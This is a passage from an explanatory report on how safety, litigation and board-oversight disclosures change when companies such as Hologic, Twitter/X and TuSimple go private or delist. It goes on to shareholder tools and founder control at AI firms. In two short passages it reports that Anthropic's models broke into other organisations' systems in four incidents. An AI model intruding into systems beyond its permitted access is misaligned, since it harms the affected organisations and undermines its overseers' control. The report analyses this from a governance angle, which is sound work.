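**Litigation.** The main case in Hologic's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to 27 December 2025 concerned BioZorb, a small device that surgeons leave in the breast to mark where a tumour was. About 200 people said it had injured them and that the instructions had not mentioned the side effects. Hologic signed a settlement on 7 January 2026 without admitting liability. It did not disclose the amount but said insurance would cover all of it.

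The settlement depended on enough of the plaintiffs accepting it. The company would probably have disclosed in its next 10-Q whether they did. Now readers have to look up the case in court records, which are public but take more effort to use and sometimes cost money. Those records would not normally show who paid the settlement, and they would not include a government inquiry that had not reached court.

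**Research spending.** Hologic reported research spending for each part of the business every quarter. In the last three months of 2025, breast-health research spending was $24.0 million, up from $21.0 million a year earlier, while diagnostics research spending fell from $32.1 million to $26.8 million. The breast-health figure also covers scanners and biopsy tools, so it doesn't show how much Hologic spent on AI or on testing the AI for errors.

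Hologic's quarterly figure for breast health research spending would still have been useful after the sale. In the press release of 7 April, the company's new chief executive, José Almeida, promised "greater resources to invest in innovation". If Hologic still filed 10-Qs, readers would notice within months if that spending dropped to $15 million a quarter. Hologic no longer publishes the figure, and no regulator publishes a replacement.

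**Cybersecurity governance.** Hologic's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2024) had a separate item on cybersecurity, as the SEC's 2023 rules required. In the risk factors, Hologic said it had experienced occasional incidents and did not believe any had materially affected the business. Hologic no longer publishes the item or the yearly assurance. Some breaches would still become public, because other laws require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose.

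**Board oversight.** All nine of Hologic's directors resigned when the sale closed, and Hologic named only one new director, Almeida. Blackstone and TPG may well have added directors since, and they may oversee product safety closely, but Hologic no longer has to file a proxy statement.

According to Hologic's 10-K, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, the company relied on a single outside manufacturer for its main laboratory instrument and on another for its bone-density business. Shortages of parts, including chips, had limited its ability to make some products, and mammography machines were especially vulnerable to these shortages. GE, a competitor in breast imaging, supplied a membrane for Hologic's cervical cancer test.

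A hospital choosing equipment for the next ten years would want to know this, but it has no obvious place to look for updates. Hologic's British subsidiaries still have to file accounts, but those cover only a small part of the group. The 8-K of 7 April doesn't give the size of the new owners' borrowing either.

| Item | In Hologic's filings | Since April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product risks | General warning that AI could misdiagnose | Studies and FDA documents remain | Never informative |
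| Recalls and regulatory correspondence | Past warning letters, without details | FDA publishes both | Continued elsewhere |
| Litigation | Number of BioZorb plaintiffs, settlement, insurance | Court records | Continued elsewhere, with gaps |
| Research spending | Quarterly figure for each business | Nothing | Ended |
| Cybersecurity governance | Who manages and oversees the risk | Nothing required | Ended |
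| Board oversight | Directors, committees, pay | One director named on closing day | Ended |
| Finances and suppliers | Audited accounts, sole suppliers | British subsidiaries' accounts only | Ended |

Hologic's old filings are still on EDGAR, so a reader can find out who supplied the company in 2025. That information will become less useful every year, and nobody outside the company will know which parts are out of date.

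### What Hologic publishes by choice

Hologic still publishes some information. It issued its fiscal 2025 sustainability report after the sale and was still promoting it on its home page in June. The report has a chapter on product quality and safety, and Hologic ranks AI among the most important issues for operating with integrity. The company also says that all its facilities take part in an outside audit programme for manufacturing and product quality.

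The report follows the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), under which makers of medical devices should disclose the number of recalls they issued and the number of deaths associated with their products. The 10-K requires neither figure. A voluntary report that fully disclosed both could therefore cover product safety better than a 10-K.

But it is harder to sue over a voluntary report than over a 10-K, and this one shows signs of less careful checking. In the opening message, Hologic's senior leaders write that the company has cut its operational emissions by 42% since 2020, but the next page gives the figure as 27%. The share of electricity from renewable sources is 54% in the message and 52% elsewhere. These differences may have an innocent explanation, such as different dates, and emissions have nothing to do with reading breast scans. Still, an auditor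 would probably have asked about differences like these in a 10-K.

The report also covers a year when Hologic was still listed. Its chart of sustainability oversight has the board of directors at the top, but that board resigned before the report came out. A better test will be whether Hologic publishes a report for fiscal 2026, about half of which it spent under private ownership, and whether it still answers the SASB questions. If it stops, Blackstone and TPG will be responsible rather than the delisting, because Hologic was free to drop the report while it was listed.

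### From Twitter to X to SpaceX

Machine learning chose many of the posts that Twitter's users saw, though Twitter was not mainly an AI company. Its successor, X, now belongs to the same business unit as the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and its shares left the New York Stock Exchange the following month. The last quarter Twitter reported was April to June 2022, when it had revenue of about $1.18 billion and about 238 million daily users who could see ads. The 10-Q for July to September was not yet due when Musk took over, and Twitter never filed it.

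Twitter's filings had occasionally revealed a safety matter early. In July 2020 the FTC sent the company a draft complaint accusing it of using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security purposes to target advertising at them. Twitter told investors within days, in a 10-Q, and put the probable cost at $150 million to $250 million. The FTC did not announce the case until May 2022, when Twitter agreed to pay $150 million. Until then, the public could learn about the complaint only from Twitter's filings or press reports about them.

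The filings also left out a lot. In August 2022 the public learned that Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, had accused the company of serious security failings and of misleading regulators about them. Twitter disputed his account, but a reader of its 10-K would not have known that the head of security thought the company's defences were so weak.

After Musk's purchase, X stopped publishing its accounts, number of employees and list of legal proceedings, as the law allowed. Outsiders pieced together its finances from other sources. Fidelity mutual funds that owned part of X had to publish estimates of what their holdings were worth, and by August 2024 one fund had cut its estimate by almost four-fifths. Bloomberg obtained figures for the first half of 2023 about a year later. In 2024 a California court unsealed a list of X's shareholders at a journalist's request. These sources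 were enough to show that the business had shrunk badly, but they did not amount to a set of accounts.

Musk also ended disclosures that securities law had never required. Twitter had published regular reports on government requests for data since 2012, and had later added the number of posts it removed and accounts it suspended. Apart from a short blog post in April 2023, X published nothing comparable about its worldwide service until September 2024. In 2023 it also began charging for data that academics had previously received free. Twitter could have made both changes while it was listed. Its shareholders might have objected, but Meta's closure of CrowdTangle suggests that their objections would have had little effect.

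Regulators outside the United States then disclosed facts that Twitter had not published even as a listed company. Australia's online safety regulator made X answer questions about its staff and published the results in January 2024. Since the takeover, X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide and its trust and safety engineers by about 80%. Twitter's 10-K had given the total number of employees, but not how many worked on safety.

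The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish some of this information regularly. It covers any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not its shares are publicly traded. X's first report, in November 2023, listed 2,294 people moderating content in the EU. The following spring, the European Commission said that X's next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators, who covered seven EU languages instead of eleven. The Act also requires yearly risk assessments and outside audits.

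So the public learned more about X's safety staff than it had ever known about Twitter's. But the Act does not require companies to publish financial accounts, and X did not fully comply with it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data and for keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements.

Figures for the whole business became public again only when Musk wanted to raise money from the public. By then xAI had bought X, in March 2025, and SpaceX had bought xAI. SpaceX submitted a confidential draft filing to the SEC on 1 April 2026 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*). Its May prospectus reported first-quarter 2026 revenue of $818 million for the unit that contains X and xAI. That was about a third less than Twitter's revenue alone in the quarter before Musk took it over (Axios, *SpaceX not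 the behemoth everyone thought*).

The new figures are less detailed than the old ones. The $818 million includes whatever xAI earned from Grok, so X's own revenue must have fallen by more than a third, but readers cannot calculate the exact drop from the total alone. The unit brought in only 17% of SpaceX's $4.69 billion revenue that quarter, so events that were material to Twitter may be too small to be material to SpaceX. Some of the information the public lost in 2022 may therefore never be available again.

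The prospectus made it clearer who controls the company. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to Axios, so he alone can decide how much X and xAI spend on safety. The prospectus also included SpaceX's reserve for lawsuits, so the public again had a figure for expected legal costs. Investors and the public had gone nearly four years without a regular, audited account of the business, and they might still not have one if SpaceX had been able to raise the money privately.

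### TuSimple's voluntary delisting

In January 2024, TuSimple announced that the benefits of being listed no longer justified the costs, and it left Nasdaq the following month. It could also deregister because it had fewer than 300 holders of record, even though many more people owned its shares through brokers. Shareholders were not bought out, so they kept their shares but stopped getting the company's reports.

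Nearly two years earlier, on 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck swerved across a highway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. When the people in the cab tried to switch on the automated driving system, it carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. If a car had been in the next lane, someone could easily have died.

The crash became public in June through data from the federal road safety regulator. The cause came out in August, when the *Wall Street Journal* described an internal TuSimple report and a federal investigation into the company's safety. TuSimple blamed human error, but outside engineers told the newspaper that a well-designed system would not have executed such an old command. At the end of August, shareholders sued, claiming that TuSimple had exaggerated how safe its trucks were. The filings therefore covered the crash only after press reports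 had made it a financial problem.

TuSimple's filings were more useful for learning who controlled the company and its technology. In an 8-K on 31 October 2022, the company announced that its board had dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou. An internal investigation had found that employees had spent paid hours working for Hydron, a truck start-up with operations in China, and that TuSimple had shared confidential information with Hydron. Hou denied wrongdoing. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the day before that the FBI, the SEC and the government committee that reviews foreign investment were looking into the relationship between the two companies.

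TuSimple's main shareholders then removed most of the board, its auditor resigned, and the company missed the deadline for its next 10-Q. Nasdaq's rules required it to announce the delay, so investors could see that something was wrong even without the accounts. A deregistered company does not have to file 10-Qs, so investors would not get this warning.

After the delisting, outsiders learned about TuSimple mainly from courts and reporters. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $189 million to settle the shareholders' lawsuit. Hou and other investors went to court, fearing that it would move its remaining cash to China. The company turned to video games and animation and renamed itself CreateAI. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TuSimple had given technical data to Chinese partners after promising the US government that it would limit such sharing.

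TuSimple had begun closing its American trucking business before it left Nasdaq, so the public probably missed little news about crashes. It lost more information about where the company's money and driving technology went. Delisting ended TuSimple's legal duty to disclose this, but its managers chose to delist when they had a lot to explain. Saving the cost of reporting was one of their stated reasons for leaving, whereas Hologic and Twitter stopped reporting because they were sold.

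### A company that kept publishing

The water industry in England has a better record on disclosure. Northumbrian Water, which supplies the north-east, was a listed company until a Hong Kong infrastructure group bought it in 2011. The industry's regulator still requires it, like every water company, to publish a yearly performance report with figures on leaks, drinking water and pollution. The Environment Agency also publishes the number of serious pollution incidents for each company. Someone who cares about sewage in rivers can find out at least as much about Northumbrian Water today as when it was listed.

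Northumbrian Water does not develop AI, and its owners disclosed the information because the law required it. As with X's reports under the Digital Services Act, the legal duty applied to the activity, so the change of owner did not affect it. Companies that voluntarily kept up the same level of safety reporting after going private are much harder to find. Hologic could become one, but only if its next reports cover product faults as well as packaging and volunteering.

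### The three cases compared

| Kind of information | Hologic, private since April 2026 | Twitter and X, private from 2022 until SpaceX's listing in 2026 | TuSimple, delisted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and investigations | Mostly still available from the FDA and courts; inquiries that have not reached either may stay hidden | Legal duty to describe lawsuits and proceedings ended in 2022; some returned with the prospectus | Crash data and the press came before filings; courts and the press remained afterwards |
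| Known weaknesses | Little lost, because the AI warnings were too general | Filings omitted the failings Zatko alleged; EU risk assessments and audits added information later | Filings did little to explain the crash; the press explained its cause |
| Safety spending and staff | Research spending by business ended; safety spending was never separate | Total staff figures ended; Australia and the EU later brought out safety staff numbers | Research spending and total staff figures ended; safety spending was not a required item |
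| Control over safety decisions | Proxy statement ended; one new director named | Shareholder list came out in court in 2024, and Musk's voting power in SpaceX with the prospectus | Filings revealed the dismissal of Hou and the links with Hydron; later disputes came out in court |
| Finances and suppliers | Accounts and supplier details ended | Accounts ended; returned in 2026 only for X and xAI together | Duty to publish accounts ended; the court fight over cash gave a partial view |
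| Silence by choice | Earnings calls stopped before the sale; sustainability report continued | Worldwide moderation reports stopped until 2024; free data for academics ended | Managers chose to delist and deregister |

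## What shareholders can force into the open

Companies write their own filings, but shareholders of a listed company can press for more. They can put a request for information to a vote, sue the company for misleading them, or demand the board's records and use them to sue the directors. Most of the safety information obtained in these ways came out in legal cases, usually after people had died.

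### Shareholder proposals

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 makes a company print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, so that all shareholders can vote on it at the annual meeting. A shareholder qualifies by holding shares worth $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Most proposals ask the board to publish a report or adopt a policy. The vote is normally advisory, so the board can ignore a majority, though directors who do so may lose votes when they stand for re-election.

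Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have voted on more than 175 proposals in five years, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. In 2026 the number of proposals about AI reached double figures for the first time, but they won an average of 7.6% of the vote, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

These averages understate outside support, because the founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. The last column of the table estimates support among other shareholders, assuming that the founders voted against every proposal and everyone else voted. If some outsiders did not vote, the true figures are higher.

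| Request in 2026 | Company | Support | Estimate without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the company will meet its climate targets despite AI's energy use | Amazon | 18.4% | One class of shares |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Assess the risks of using other people's data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
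| Set up a workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon | 0.001% | One class of shares |
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |

Excluding the founders' votes, support for the energy request was about the same at all three companies. But outside shareholders also rejected every AI request in the table, while about two-thirds of them supported equal voting rights. None of the AI requests covered how often a company's models had failed or the results of its safety tests.

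Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the boards opposed the energy requests and said they already published enough about the climate. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the sponsor of the audit committee proposal argued that a formal duty would assure shareholders that Alphabet's board was overseeing material AI risks. Glass Lewis suspects that some investors agreed about the risk but thought audit committees already had too much to do.

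Support has been higher at big technology companies without a controlling founder. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple backed a request for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That December, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft backed a request about AI training data. The campaign group that proposed it later made a request on the same subject at Alphabet and Meta.

A shareholder vote can lead a company to publish a safety report. In 2018, about 69% of the votes at the gun maker Sturm Ruger supported a request from religious investors for a report on gun violence and safer products. The company published one in February 2019 and used it mainly to defend what it was already doing. No AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta has come close to that level of support, and few shareholder proposals at any company do. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals to American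 companies in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, and only about 7% of those that went to a vote won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Rule 14a-8 applies only to companies with shares registered under Section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, so it stopped covering Hologic in April. Shareholders of a private company can raise a question with its board, but the company does not have to publish the question or its answer.

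### The SEC's plan to scrap the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency the power to make such a rule, and that a federal rule has kept the states from developing their own.

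Most shareholders vote by authorising management to cast their votes for them. The SEC also wants to let management use those votes against a proposal that the company left off its voting form but the sponsor raises at the meeting, unless the shareholder has ticked a box to forbid it.

The public could comment until 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). McRitchie, a shareholder activist who opposes the change, notes that the SEC expects the change to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, and that it puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. The evidence he cites for such benefits is mostly about governance and share prices, not safety. Experts told Webb and Gambetta that a lawsuit could pause the rescission (*SEC shareholder proposal changes*, 2026).

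The rule is still in force in early December, but SEC staff no longer tell companies that ask whether they would object to leaving out a proposal. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) reports that staff stopped answering most such requests in November 2025 and all of them on 14 August 2026. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that this "did not create the chaos that many feared" and that shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over excluded proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*.

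In 2025, when the staff still reviewed disputed exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them reached the ballot anyway. In 2026, without that review, it tried to exclude seven and none reached the ballot. A small number of lawsuits does not show that the exclusions were justified, because someone with $25,000 of shares is unlikely to sue Amazon over an advisory vote.

If the SEC scraps the rule, the state where a company is incorporated will matter more. Texas lets listed companies restrict proposals to shareholders who own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company, and who solicit the holders of two-thirds of the votes. Shareholders of Exxon Mobil and Dell voted in 2026 to move their incorporation to Texas, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026).

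### Suits over misleading statements

Shareholders who bought at a price inflated by a false statement can bring a class action. Under the 1995 law that protects forecasts, they normally get no internal documents until a judge has decided that the case can go ahead, so they have to write their complaint from press reports and the accounts of former employees. Most cases that go ahead settle before trial, and the documents usually stay confidential.

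The SEC can demand documents much earlier. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over the 737 MAX airliner. After the first of the plane's two fatal crashes, in October 2018, Boeing publicly called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC revealed that, before Boeing made this statement, an internal review had found a continuing safety issue in the plane's flight-control software. Outsiders would want to hear about a known weakness like this, but the SEC's order came nearly four years after the crash.

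SpaceX has made even this tool less useful to its shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how the company moved such claims into arbitration, keeping most features of a federal securities case but not the class action. SpaceX's terms also stop shareholders from combining their cases and waive jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). A shareholder who lost $500 because SpaceX hid a fault in Grok would have to pursue the claim alone, and the public would probably never see the evidence.

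Investors in private companies can also sue for fraud, as Theranos's investors did. But private companies have fewer investors, and those investors have no market price whose fall would alert them that something is wrong.

### Boeing's board records

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Bad faith is very hard to prove for anyone outside the board.

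Section 220, another part of Delaware law, lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect some of a company's internal records before suing. According to *Max Oversight Duties*, a law journal article, Boeing shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents with 630,000 pages after the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, and their whole case depended on these documents.

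The two crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders used the records to show how little Boeing's directors had asked about safety. According to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for plane safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers had no set process for reporting safety problems to the board.

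The records also contradicted David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive. He had told the press that the board met very quickly after the first crash, but its first call about the crash took place more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The judge, Zurn (2021), treated Calhoun's account as false in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*.

Zurn let the main claims proceed in September 2021 because she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags before the second, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid all of it, and Boeing agreed to change how it oversees safety, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative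 Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021).

There was no trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. The public had learned much more about the plane's engineering from a congressional investigation, which published its report in 2020, than from the shareholders' suit. But the suit gave the fullest account of the board, and AI operators disclose little in their filings about who controls safety decisions beyond names and voting rights.

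Shareholders could probably bring a similar suit against an AI operator only after a disaster, too. Anthropic's shareholders could ask for board records about the four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, but they would need some evidence of wrongdoing to get the records. If the records showed that the board had discussed the incidents and asked for changes, such a suit would fail.

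Shareholders of unlisted companies can also use Section 220. The case that revived such suits involved Blue Bell, a privately held ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. A shareholder used the company's board minutes to argue that the directors had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2019. Blue Bell had many outside shareholders, but after a take-private like Hologic's, the buyer is normally the only shareholder and has no reason to publish anything.

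### New limits in Delaware and Texas

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed what shareholders can inspect. They can normally get formal documents such as minutes, governance policies and material given to the board, but not emails. A court can order more if the company has no minutes, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need.

Shareholders also cannot easily fill the gap with documents from other lawsuits. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, shareholders sued the directors again. In 2025 Zurn ruled that they had to write their complaint from the records they got under Section 220 and could not first have the court make Boeing hand over more, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

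The 2021 case might still have survived these limits, because much of it relied on what was missing from the minutes. But shareholders would have found it harder to show what directors wrote to each other privately while reassuring the public.

Texas law goes further, excluding most emails and text messages from the records that shareholders can inspect. It also protects directors of listed companies unless a plaintiff can show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law. Oversight suits like the one against Boeing usually accuse directors of not asking questions, which would rarely meet that test. SpaceX has also adopted the 3% ownership requirement for such suits.

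### Control by founders and a foundation

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Such structures let founders sell most of a company while keeping most of its votes.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A. The seven founders jointly hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Suppose a shareholder proposed that Anthropic publish how many people it employs to test models for dangerous abilities. Even if 90% of the Class A votes supported the proposal, it would get about 45% of the total vote, and the founders could defeat it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the public's votes will generally not change any result.

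If the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split the same way as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would then matter more, since it elects most of the directors and its powers don't expire. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

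Musk controls SpaceX through his majority of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control* put his stake at 42.5% of the equity. According to The Texas Lawbook, New York's state and city comptrollers and California's largest public pension fund sent a letter in May objecting to six features of this arrangement, including the limits on removing Musk and the mandatory arbitration. A critic in The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) said that the arrangement closes off voting, lawsuits and proposals to shareholders at the same time.

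OpenAI would go public with a different arrangement. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the company, but its power comes from a special Class N share, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles do not define. The foundation could sell its whole 26% and keep these powers.

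Aguilar and Bracy, who campaign for closer oversight of OpenAI, want the SEC to delay the IPO or attach conditions until the company explains what this means for investors. The arrangement could benefit safety, since the foundation must put its mission before the share price. But outsiders cannot tell how often the foundation has used its authority, and new shareholders could not replace a board that refused to tell them. California's attorney general can demand answers and has confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, but these investigations are normally confidential.

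Founder control weakens shareholders' votes much more than their rights in court. A small shareholder in Anthropic can still use Section 220, even if the founders object.

| Tool | Anthropic (listed, Delaware) | SpaceX (listed, Texas) | OpenAI (private, Delaware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Public vote, which the founders can defeat | Public vote, which Musk can defeat | No public vote |
| Suits over misleading statements | Class action in open court | Arbitration without a class action | Possible, but few investors and no market price |
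| Board records | Formal records, for a proper purpose | Formal records, with most emails excluded | Same right as at Anthropic, unless the holder has waived it |
| Suits against directors | Open to small shareholders | 3% stake needed | Open to shareholders, most of whom have agreed to confidentiality |

### What private investors can see

Large investors in a private company usually negotiate a right to information. A typical venture-capital contract gives them quarterly and yearly accounts, a budget and the chance to question managers. Some also get a board seat or permission to attend board meetings. These investors may therefore learn more than any shareholder in a listed company, but they promise to keep what they learn secret. Companies often ask employees who receive shares to waive their right to inspect company records.

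An investor who discovers a serious fault has financial reasons to keep quiet too. If a fund has a $2 billion stake in an AI developer and hears that a safeguard is failing, it can press the managers to fix it, but a public warning would reduce the value of that stake. Private pressure may well make the system safer, though a hospital that uses the system would not know there had been a problem.

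Court cases sometimes make such information public. Musk's suit against OpenAI, which reached trial in 2026, put many of the company's early documents on the public record, including pages from the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about whether to turn the nonprofit into a business. In a deposition released before the trial, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, described a 52-page memo he had sent to independent directors before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also said the board discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman.

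These documents show a lot about who controlled OpenAI and how far its directors trusted its chief executive, but much less about faults in its models. Some were almost nine years old when the public saw them. Musk sued as a co-founder and donor who could afford years of litigation, so ordinary investors in private companies could not simply copy his approach.

### The mine-safety study

Investors' attention might improve safety even if it reveals nothing new. The best evidence comes from American mines. An explosion killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by requiring companies to include mine-safety records in their SEC filings.

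Anyone could already find these records on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, so the law repeated them where investors would see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this to separate the effect of putting facts in a filing from the effect of making them public.

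The study compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. The same agency inspected all the mines, so a general crackdown after the explosion should have affected both groups. Suppose injuries per hour worked fell by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. Without the filings, the first group's injury rate would also have fallen by 20%, to 80% of its earlier level. It fell to 70% instead, so the estimated effect of the filings would be a 12.5% reduction.

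Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a study that covered 151 mine owners that reported to the SEC. At their mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners improved safety by slowing work or adding staff.

Christensen and colleagues think the filings worked by making investors more aware of the dangers. They tested this with imminent danger orders, which owners had to report on Form 8-K. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in an 8-K as when it appeared only on MSHA's website. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also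 1.4 percentage points worse if the citation appeared in both places. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value after disclosing an imminent danger order. Managers who expected such reactions had a reason to prevent the orders.

The researchers could not assign mines to the two groups at random. SEC-registered owners tend to be larger, and Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so politicians and reporters may have watched listed companies more closely after the explosion. That scrutiny could explain part of the improvement. Operators report their own injuries and might have started to hide some, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by nearly as much.

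Woody, a law professor, objects that the rule stretches the idea of materiality too far and leaves out private mines. The study supports her second point, because if repeating safety records in filings prevents injuries, miners at private companies miss that benefit even though their work is just as dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

The mine study is some evidence that taking a company private can harm safety even when the safety facts stay public. The FDA still publishes Hologic's recalls after the company's delisting, but managers may take public facts more seriously when investors also read them in a filing. The study measured what happened when this reporting in filings began, and safety may not fall as much as it rose when the reporting ends. Hologic's filings also never contained a table of recalls and injuries like the one that mine owners must publish.

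Such a table would be hard to produce for frontier models. MSHA inspects every underground mine at least four times a year and sorts violations into standard categories, so an investor can compare two owners. AI developers choose their own tests and decide what counts as an incident. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four intrusions, and a developer that hadn't searched again would have reported fewer incidents and looked safer. A rule that only counted reported incidents could reward companies for searching less thoroughly.

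Investors might also react less. An imminent danger order can stop work at a mine and cut its owner's income at once, while a single accident is likely to be a tiny cost for a company worth over $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares have moved by 10% or more in a day for reasons unrelated to any accident, so a fall of 0.39% would be impossible to notice. Founder control would weaken the effect further, because shareholders could sell their shares but not threaten to replace the board. Managers and staff who own shares would still lose money if the price fell.

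*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on such reporting, distinguishes between rules that tell investors what could cost the company money and rules that also cover the harm a company does to others. The mine rule requires owners to list deaths and serious violations whatever their financial effect, while the AI warnings in today's 10-Ks depend on whether the risk is material to investors. The review also warns that companies may respond with vague standard language or stop the activity they would have to report. A developer might, for example, stop running tests that could produce embarrassing results.

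Driverless vehicles would be a better place to try the idea. Their operators already have to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and some publish the miles they drive, so an investor could calculate a crash rate. Alphabet does not have to report the crashes of Waymo, its driverless-taxi company, again in its 10-K. If the SEC required it to, researchers could compare Waymo's record with those of private competitors, as Christensen and colleagues did with mines.

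## Private-equity owners and the safety record under them

Until April 2026 Hologic had many thousands of shareholders. Its only shareholder is now Hopper Parent Inc., which Blackstone and TPG set up to buy it and which has owners of its own. When a founder keeps a company private, outsiders can't see its accounts but usually know who is in charge. After a private-equity buyout, they may also struggle to find out who controls the company, how much it owes and who is taking money out of it.

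Private-equity ownership doesn't necessarily make a company dangerous, and some businesses have become safer after buyouts. The evidence comes from studies of nursing homes, hospitals, factories, restaurants and oil wells. None of these studies measures AI safety.

### Who owns Hologic

Most of the money in a private-equity fund comes from pension funds, insurers, universities, governments and rich individuals. These investors are limited partners, who don't run the fund and can lose only what they put in. A manager such as Blackstone or TPG raises the money, chooses what to buy and controls the fund through a company called the general partner. Managers traditionally charge about 2% of the money each year and keep 20% of the profits. A fund usually lasts about ten years, so it has to sell every company it buys, often after about five years.

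Hologic's *Schedule 14A* (2025), the proxy statement for the shareholder vote on the sale, lists two Blackstone funds and three TPG funds as buyers. The funds agreed to invest in Hopper Parent "directly or indirectly through one or more intermediate entities", which allows any number of holding companies in between. A subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and an affiliate of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also have what Hologic calls significant minority investments. The announcement doesn't give their size.

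Holding companies can reduce taxes and make borrowing easier, but they also help shield owners from liability. Patients injured by a faulty Hologic scanner could sue Hologic, but courts rarely let injured people collect from the parent companies and funds that own it.

| Link in the chain | At Hologic | Information it gets | What the public can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund investors | Pension funds and others | Fund accounts and an estimated value for each company | Some pension funds' commitments, fees and returns |
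| Manager | Blackstone and TPG | Almost anything it asks the company for | Form ADV, and the managers' own 10-Ks |
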